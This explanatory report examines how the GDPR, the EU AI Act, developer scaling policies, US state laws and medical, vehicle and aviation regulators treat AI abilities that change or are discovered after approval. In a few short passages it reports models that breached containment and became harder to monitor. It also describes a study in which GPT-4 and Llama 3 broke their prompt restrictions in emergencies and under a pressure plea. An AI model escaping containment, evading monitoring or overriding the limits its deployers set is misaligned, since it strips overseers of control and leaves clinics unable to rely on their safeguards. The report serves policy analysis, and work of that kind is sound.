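The supplier needs a justification even for the chart of empty homes. It collected the readings for purposes such as billing, and the GDPR generally forbids reusing them for an incompatible purpose. Customers are unlikely to expect the sales department to use the readings to time its calls.

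Testing for the ability can itself involve health data, because the analyst needs to know which customers are ill. A supplier therefore needs a legal basis for the test as well as for any later use of the result.

### When the impact assessment needs a review

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Large-scale processing of health data requires one, and so does extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Article 35(11) requires the controller to review, where necessary, whether the processing still follows the assessment, at least when the risk changes.

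This wording fits the analyst's discovery better than the AI Act's rule on substantial modification does, because the risk can change while the system stays the same. Suppose that before the discovery there was one chance in 1,000 that someone at the supplier would misuse the pattern within a year. Once the sales department has seen the chart, the chance might be one in five. The possible harm to each customer is the same, but 200 times as likely. Risk depends on what people are likely to do with the data, so the supplier would be wrong to argue that the risk never changed because the data always contained the pattern.

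Article 35(11) sets no fixed interval for reviews and leaves the controller to judge whether one is necessary. If the supplier never needed an impact assessment for demand forecasting, it has nothing to review, although it may need a first assessment if it plans to use the inference. The Digital Omnibus would introduce EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need an assessment. Exempting demand forecasting would save suppliers work but remove an occasion to ask what the forecasts reveal.

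AI agents make it harder to judge when to carry out a review. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance that treats an agent as a means of processing data, so the organisation that uses it remains responsible. The guidance also discusses the risks of agents' memory and their access to other services. An agent's notes on a customer may together reveal an illness that no employee decided to record, so the supplier would have to review what the agent has stored as well as its instructions.

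### A US ruling on smart meters

The city of Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and installed smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes. Each meter produces about 2,900 readings a month, compared with one from a traditional meter. A residents' group sued, and in 2018 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because they reveal what happens inside a home.

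The court reached this conclusion without evidence that the city had inferred anything about particular residents. It accepted the group's claims about what the readings could show because the case had not reached the stage where those claims would be tested. The judgment is therefore not evidence of how accurate such inferences are.

The residents still lost, because the court considered the search reasonable. The court reasoned that the city was modernising its grid rather than looking for crimes, and that its policy stopped the police from getting the data without a warrant or court order. It warned that shorter intervals between readings, or easier access for police or other officials, could change the result.

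The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so the ruling would not bind a private supplier, whereas the GDPR covers both government and private suppliers. The ruling also leaves open what happens if the software improves while the meters and access rules stay the same. If a model could infer from 15-minute readings what once required readings every minute, it would intrude on residents as much as taking more frequent readings would.

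## What happens when the law or a developer classifies models by ability?

Suppose a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose language model. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. In this example, from CERRE, the tool is high-risk because it is used for recruiting, and it would be even if the model were mediocre. The AI Act covers the model itself in a separate chapter, which classifies models by what they can do. A new ability could therefore change the model's class without changing the tool's.

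### The systemic-risk class

Providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for identifying these models. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model's actual abilities override this test, so a model trained with ten times as much computing that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

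Much heavier duties apply to a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what has been recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

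A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and puts it in the class, although the two versions might be hard to tell apart in use.

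The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before they start and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The total is cumulative, so if a provider releases a model at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to improve it, the model exceeds the threshold while customers are already using it.

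A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite the computing used to train it, for example by submitting test scores well below those of the leading models. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The provider cannot base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission treats a dangerous ability that a good filter blocks as a risk the provider still has to manage.

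The Commission can also designate a model that is below the computing threshold. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computing. A European Commission Q&A page adds the model's number of users, its scalability, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities.

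A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" only if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the class or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and at least a simple majority of its members must agree (voting rule reproduced in Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

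The new panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes their first in-person meeting on 23 November. By then the panel had contributed to the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, but the Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

### Whether an unchanged model can move up

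Under the law, a model can enter the systemic-risk class after release without any change to its parameters. Lawmakers expected some abilities to be discovered after release. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces their remark that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market".

A model trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would start outside the class. If users connected it two years later to a program that let it test its own work, and it then found software flaws as well as the leading models do, the Commission could designate it based on its capabilities and access to tools. The Commission could also designate a model that had simply become very popular, since the number of users is one of the criteria.

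However, the provider would probably not have to report the discovery. Article 52 requires notice whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, which seems to include those found later, but under the guidelines only the computing thresholds trigger this duty for now. The Commission would then have to learn about the ability from users, researchers or the scientific panel. It is also unclear whether matching the best models at one task counts as having high-impact capabilities, because the definition refers to capabilities in general.

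According to the guidelines, when the Commission accepts a provider's arguments for keeping a model out of the class, its decision will require the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or it becomes known that they were substantially incomplete or incorrect. Suppose the Commission kept a model out of the class because it solved only 20% of a set of hard problems, and a new prompt raises this to 70%. The model is the same, but the provider now has good reason to think that the Commission decided on incomplete facts. This is the clearest requirement to report a latent ability among the rules for general-purpose models, although Article 52 itself does not contain it.

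The standard for the class also rises over time, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level. Suppose the leading models score 60 on a test in 2026 and 80 in 2028. A weaker model scores 45 at release, and a technique discovered in 2028 raises its score to 65. That is higher than the leading models' scores in 2026 but well below their scores in 2028, so the model might stay outside the class.

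One argument for a moving standard is that if many models can already do something and defenders have adapted, one more such model adds little risk. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others. A model's help with making a pathogen would be just as useful to an attacker after a newer model offered better help. The Commission could still choose to designate such a model based on capability evaluations.

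The Commission has not made designation a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed further rules on the designation criteria among the work the Commission would postpone that year. The Commission can still use the criteria in the Act itself, but outsiders have little basis for predicting how it will apply them.

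An unplanned ability will rarely change the class of the leading models, because they are already in the class it would put them in. It matters for these models if it requires the provider to reassess the risks.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the life of one model, so a company could update a model for five years without creating a "new" one in the legal sense. The rules for high-risk systems depend on whether each change is a substantial modification. A provider in the systemic-risk class has to assess risks continuously instead, which avoids some arguments about when an update is large enough to matter.

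The position differs if another company modifies the model. In principle, that company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original:

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute.

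If the original model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the line is a third of that, or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for other general-purpose models. A company that crosses the line when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of another systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, but its documentation duties cover only what it changed.

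The guidelines use a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing. A fixed limit would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones.

But computing is a poor measure of how much ability a modification adds. The further training that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original training, at least 33 times below the threshold. A company could give a model a dangerous new skill with that little computing and still count as an ordinary user of somebody else's model under this test.

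The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the test as forward-looking. It also calls the test indicative, so it could presumably still treat a modification that used little compute but had a large effect as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sounds firmer. It says companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold. A company that reads only the FAQ would see little reason to test how its modification had changed the model.

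The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For a model that anyone can download, that means testing before release what abilities a stranger could add with a modest budget.

### Reassessment under the Code of Practice

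Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models, so the code is the main reference for now. Its safety and security commitments, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), apply only to models with systemic risk.

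A signatory has to carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model. After that, it runs lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at "trigger points" that it defines in advance. The code suggests basing these on:

- time
- training compute
- development stages
- user access
- inference compute, meaning the computing used to produce answers
- affordances, such as the tools a model can use.

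This list matches how systems gain unplanned abilities better than the rule on substantial modification does. A provider that multiplies its model's token budget by ten, or connects it to a search engine, has an obvious reason to test it again even though the parameters are the same. Under the code, providers should also consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software that others will build around the model.

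A user who discovers a better prompt has not passed any such trigger point. The provider would have to notice the discovery through two other duties in the code, monitoring the model after release and taking account of serious incidents. If any of these checks gives worrying results, the provider must broaden or deepen its assessment, or repeat the full assessment.

Each signatory also has a written framework for assessing and limiting risks, which it must review every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such ground is that a model "has developed or is likely to develop materially changed capabilities". The discovery of a latent ability probably also calls for a review, even though the model had the ability all along and so arguably did not "develop" it. Samwald and colleagues also include changes in the risks themselves, and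 they ask signatories to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and limiting systemic risk.

The code would offer less protection to someone whom a model can identify from their anonymous writing. Systemic risks can include effects on fundamental rights, but they must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A provider could reasonably investigate whether mass identification of anonymous writers meets that test. The provider could also decide that it does not, and concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons.

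### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers classified their models by ability before the law required it. They typically name a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and promise stricter safeguards for any model that has it. Their policies differ in what prompts a new assessment.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two triggers for a new full assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in "effective compute" over the last fully assessed model. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing, so a model with twice the computing and twice the efficiency would qualify. The second was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure how much they added.

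Google DeepMind announced a similar approach in 2024. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends more on events. It applies to new frontier models and to significant changes in how the company offers an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. It also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability.

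Time-based triggers work better for latent abilities because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change first. If a technique such as step-by-step prompting spreads among users in March, a scheduled assessment in June can include it. A trigger based only on training compute would never make the company retest the model.

There seems to be no public case of a developer moving a released model to a stricter level because of an ability discovered later. The known moves happened at launch. For example, Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had.

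The lack of cases does not show that old models never pass a threshold. Developers replace their models often and have little commercial reason to test those they are about to retire. Reclassifying a model late would also be awkward for its developer, because it would imply that customers had been using the model with weaker safeguards than the developer's policy required. The developer could not add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

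A developer can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised theirs since 2024, sometimes for good reasons. A threshold written before anyone had seen a model with the abilities it describes may turn out to be vague or badly placed. But this also means that a company that finds its model close to a limit has a say in where the limit should be.

### Three US state laws

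California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives these company policies some legal weight. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

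New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year.

In California, a newly discovered ability that has harmed nobody is generally not a critical incident, so the developer does not have to report it as one. Whether the developer has to test the model again depends mostly on its own framework. The Illinois audits could make a difference because an outside auditor may ask whether a company carried out the reassessments it promised.

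### Thresholds that age and claims that need checking

Classifying models by ability lets lawmakers and developers impose duties before anyone misuses a model. Under this approach, Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws mattered from the day it appeared, whatever purpose Anthropic's manual gave for the model. A rule based on purpose would not have applied until someone built or advertised a hacking tool.

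Regulators cannot measure a model's abilities directly. Test results depend on how hard the testers tried, so the EU uses training compute as a proxy that companies can calculate in advance. This proxy goes out of date in two ways.

As computing gets cheaper, more models pass the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold without being among the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change it without new legislation by the Parliament and Council. Raising the threshold would free providers of middling models from heavy duties and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies.

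Better methods cause the opposite error, leaving a highly capable model below the threshold. Suppose a model took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and a new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 takes almost no compute to apply. On tests where that gain holds, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the threshold, but its official compute total has barely changed. Raising the threshold would make this error more common, so it makes sense only if the Commission also becomes more willing to designate models by their measured abilities.

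The EU system also relies heavily on what providers disclose. Providers estimate how much computing they use, choose their trigger points and run most of the evaluations. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results for itself.

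According to the European Commission, the AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require measures against a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

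The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that had already made headlines. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which it could do because others had published the evidence. The Office has no such evidence to start from when only the provider has noticed an ability, and the guidelines do not require the provider to report it unless a computing threshold or an earlier exemption is involved.

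## How do medicine, road vehicles and aviation handle systems that change after approval?

The AI Office often has to learn about a model's new abilities from its provider. Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft also depend on manufacturers for information, but they have dealt with changes to approved products for much longer. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get a change approved before making it.

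### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that detects disease or helps to treat it. A manufacturer generally has to apply again if it changes a device's intended use or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI that the manufacturer retrains every few months, this could mean a new application each time. US law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

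According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, a plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies how often updates will come, whether the software will apply them automatically, and whether every copy will get the same update.
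- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and deliver the update to users.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The August 2025 edition recommends the same three elements.

The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few changes in their plans, each specific enough to test. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

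The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If each of four updates loses 1.5 points, every version passes a comparison with the previous one, but the device ends up at 84%. The second update, at 87%, would fail a comparison with the original. Comparing with the original protects against gradual decline in whatever the plan measures, but it would not reveal abilities the plan doesn't cover.

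A plan can also allow different updates at different hospitals. If a manufacturer adapted its software separately to 50 hospitals, it would have 50 slightly different models, and one might gain an ability that the others lack.

By law, a plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) to be unsuitable for a plan, because their safety is hard to judge in advance. A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, support for new makes of scanner, or better performance for a group of patients the device already serves. The AI Act has a similar allowance for learning that the provider declared in advance.

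### A monitor that learns to predict

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing many more real cases.

In the first scenario, the retrained model does this. For instance, false alarms might fall from ten a day to six while the share of real cases detected drops from 90% to 89%, within an agreed margin of two points. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without applying again.

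In the second scenario, the retrained model is no more accurate than before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's indications for use, but has to apply again because the plan included no methods for testing predictions and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's example assumes that the manufacturer notices the acquired ability to predict and wants to advertise it. The outcome is less clear if either assumption fails. Suppose an update cuts false alarms as planned and also gives the device the ability to predict, but the manufacturer makes no claim about prediction. The update seems to comply with the plan. If the FDA found out about the new ability, it could still argue that the ability affects safety, for example because alarms sound for patients who look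 stable and nurses learn to ignore them.

Doctors might also discover the ability themselves and start relying on it. Under US regulations, an authorised device's intended use does not change just because the manufacturer knows that doctors use it for an unapproved purpose.

Other examples in the guidance show how narrow a plan is. A manufacturer retrains software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays, using the same collection of images, so that it can also detect a collapsed lung. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer needs a new application because the plan did not mention detecting a collapsed lung. Another manufacturer wants to offer its skin-lesion software directly to patients. The analysis would be much the same, but patients using the software alone would face risks that the plan did not consider, so this change also needs a new application.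 A third manufacturer makes a change that its plan does cover, but has to apply again because it checks the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

### Advice from software that nobody submitted

A change plan only helps if the software is a medical device and the manufacturer has applied for authorisation. US law excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. Software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

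- It is not intended to analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It is intended to display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

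Every condition concerns the software's intended use. Software that advises patients is a device. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because a professional would have too little time to check its reasoning.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still counts as a device, but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The change first appeared in a version dated 6 January, which the FDA replaced on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment.

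Under the new guidance, this leniency can apply to a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not to one that uses the same data to predict the risk over the next 24 hours. Even if a model built for the first task turns out to be good at the second, its legal status would depend on which task its manufacturer intended.

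General-purpose language models can easily give advice that crosses this line. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports tests of two of them. The details below come from its preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024). The models were the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, neither of which the FDA had authorised for clinical decisions.

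They told each model that it was an unauthorised decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that it could only support a professional's judgement, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency. They then made three requests in each of five medical fields. The first was for advice on preventive care, the second concerned an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and the third was a plea from someone who claimed to be "just an intern" who didn't know what to do. They repeated each set five times, which gave 25 responses per model for each kind of request.

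| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rules | Llama 3 responses that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 had a clean result for preventive care, but in four responses it first displayed advice that broke the rules, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. A plain question about an emergency was enough to get the models to break the rules, without the plea that was meant to trick them into it.

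All the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, would be normal for a bystander to follow, but some, such as GPT-4's suggestion of intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, was suitable only for trained staff. The study shows that written instructions did not keep the models within legal limits, but it is not evidence that the models harmed anyone. In an emergency, refusing to give advice might be worse for the patient than giving it.

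The sample was also small. If the 25 responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for Llama 3's 52% would run from about 34% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger because the responses came from only five scenarios. Both models are now old, and the preprint's figures come from a single set of instructions. Newer models might follow the rules more strictly, but they could also give more detailed advice when they break them.

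The FDA's 2026 leniency would probably not cover the emergency advice, because software for time-critical decisions still fails the fourth condition. But a general chatbot does not become a device just by producing device-like output, because the legal definition depends on intended use. If a company has never submitted its chatbot to the FDA, there is no authorised version to compare a new one with and no change plan to check it against. A clinic that installs the chatbot with a prompt forbidding emergency advice cannot rely on the prompt to prevent it.

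Weissman and colleagues suggest either better ways to limit a model's output or a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of a system with such broad uses. Others would apply the existing rules more strictly. In *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile), two students argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device, because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms.

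On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for views on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Under this approach, a new ability would raise a device's assessed risk if it let the device act with less supervision, for example by ordering tests. The paper is not a rule, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments gave the FDA competing advice.

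### Significant changes to European medical devices

In the EU, medical devices certified under older laws can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their type, but only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. After such a change, the device needs a certificate under the current Medical Device Regulation. A group of national medical device authorities has published guidance on significant changes to these devices, known as MDCG 2020-3.

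In the guidance's flow chart for software, significant changes include a changed algorithm, a new diagnostic feature, a new channel for exchanging data with other systems, and an algorithm that takes over a decision the user previously made. Bug fixes and security patches are usually not significant, as long as the device works as before.

If the intensive-care monitor were one of these older devices, adding a prediction feature would clearly be a significant change. Even retraining it to reduce false alarms might count as changing the algorithm, and the chart has no equivalent of the FDA's plan for clearing such retraining in advance. But if a researcher found that the existing model could already predict instability, the chart would not apply, because every question in it is about a change the manufacturer has made.

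For devices certified under the current Regulation, an outside body has to approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The manufacturer also has to define, estimate and reduce the device's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this requirement conflicts with the general capabilities of language models, even when a company has specialised a model for one medical task. For instance, a company that sells a model for summarising discharge letters can list the ways a summary might be wrong, but would find it much harder to list everything else that doctors might ask the model to do.

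### Software updates in cars

Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly, although the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to approved vehicles. The manufacturer must first show that it has a reliable system for managing updates. The authority's certificate for this system lasts at most three years.

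For each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether it affects anything covered by the approval. It has to check whether the earlier test results still describe the vehicle, and whether the update adds, changes or enables a function that was absent or switched off at approval. If the approval is affected, the approval authority must extend it or grant a new one before the manufacturer releases the update. Software that matters for an approval can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check, for example, whether a car's steering software is an approved version.

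"Enables" covers a function that the manufacturer built into the car but left switched off, so a later update that switches it on is a change. But this applies only to functions the manufacturer knows about. If a researcher finds that a camera for detecting tired drivers can also recognise who is driving, there is no update to assess.

The manufacturer also has to identify how the updated system depends on others in the vehicle. This would help with a problem like the one in CERRE's hospital example, where an update to one system's risk scores changes the point at which another system raises an alarm. Identifying these dependencies is easier in a car than in a hospital, because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle.

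Manufacturers of automated driving systems have further duties after sale. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to report serious events promptly and submit regular reports on how their systems perform on the road. These requirements are partly meant to find situations nobody anticipated during development. The reports should reveal that a car behaves dangerously in an unusual kind of roadworks, but they probably wouldn't reveal that its camera has always been able to recognise the driver.

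### Fixed models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written its AI guidance for models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers such models, as do the more formal specifications for trustworthy AI that it proposed in November 2025. The specifications apply to systems that assist people or work with them. EASA consulted on the proposal until February 2026 and planned to follow it with proposals for particular areas of aviation.

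Aviation requires very low failure rates, which helps explain this caution. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on evidence about how they designed and checked the system, and they add backups so that one faulty component cannot cause a crash. If a model kept learning in flight, much of that evidence would describe an earlier version of it.

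A frozen model can still have latent abilities. Aviation's method for finding unintended functions works well for ordinary software but poorly for neural networks. Engineers write a test for each requirement, run all the tests and look for code that never ran. They have to explain or remove that code because it may do something nobody asked for. A neural network runs almost the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test can run every line of the program without showing what else the network has learned.

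EASA's approach instead emphasises control of the training data, tests of the model on new cases, and a precise description of the conditions in which it may operate. A system that helps pilots find the runway might be limited to daylight and certain kinds of airport, with a monitor that warns when conditions are outside those limits. These measures should reduce surprises in flight, but they would not show an assessor whether the model can also identify other airlines' aircraft on the ground.

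If the manufacturer retrains a frozen model, the new version is a design change that needs approval. A change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness counts as minor, and an approved design organisation can often approve it itself. EASA generally reviews more significant changes.

### An ability found in an unchanged product

All these sectors have procedures for changes that manufacturers announce. Discoveries in unchanged products fall under other rules, which mostly concern danger.

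| Sector | What usually leads to a new review? | What could catch an ability found in an unchanged product? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant change outside the plan, or a new intended use | Reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| EU medical devices | A significant change in design or purpose | Monitoring of risks and of use outside the stated purpose |
| Road vehicles | An update that affects the approval | Incident reports and recalls |
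| Aviation | A change to the approved design | Incident reports and mandatory safety orders |

If EASA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring every operator to fix it, even if the design hasn't changed since approval. Road safety regulators can also act when a vehicle hasn't changed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation into whether Autopilot did enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. An unplanned ability that endangered passengers could lead to similar measures.

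An ability that works well and injures nobody is unlikely to appear in reports of accidents or malfunctions. The most useful rule for such cases is in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. When manufacturers follow up a device's clinical performance after sale, they must look for emerging risks and for systematic misuse or "off-label" use (use outside the stated purpose), and check whether the stated purpose is still correct. If many hospitals started using the unchanged monitor to predict instability, its manufacturer should notice and respond. This follow-up would miss an ability that only a researcher knows about, because people have to use an ability often enough for a pattern to appear.

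Manufacturers also have more incentive to report some abilities than others. If a monitor can predict instability, its manufacturer may want to sell that function, which gives it a reason to apply to the FDA. There is no such commercial reason to report that X-ray software turns out to encode patients' race, and the discovery would not count as a change or a malfunction.

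## How could certificates be made to stay valid?

Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft mostly reopen an approval after a change or an accident. An analyst's discovery that a forecasting system reveals empty homes is neither, so it would usually not prompt a review. Researchers have proposed certificates better suited to such discoveries, but most of the designs exist only on paper or in simulations.

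### Certificates that expire

The simplest design is to give each certificate an end date. Article 44 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits a notified body's certificate to four years for systems on the Annex III list and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can extend it after a reassessment, and the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. But biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that ever need a notified body. Providers assess the others, such as hiring tools, themselves, and those assessments have no end date. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, objects that the Act's conformity assessment never expires, which is true of self-assessed systems but not of those certified by a notified body.

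Renewal requires someone to re-examine a system even if it hasn't changed, so it can catch abilities that were present from the start or that people have since learned to elicit. But it may come late. If someone discovers an ability at a random point in a four-year term, the next renewal is two years away on average. Renewal also depends on what the assessor tests. An assessor who only measures the forecaster's error again will renew the certificate, so the rules would have to require a search for unplanned abilities that uses current methods and research.

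*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that an authority could revoke at any time. It would be a signed digital file covering one system in one place for one purpose. The file would include any conditions, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the evidence, so that later tampering could be detected. A hospital's or insurer's software could check whether the certificate was still in force. The authority could revoke it in response to new information, such as a serious incident or drift, and presumably also the discovery of an unplanned ability.

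To get a certificate, a system needs five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The rule is

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,
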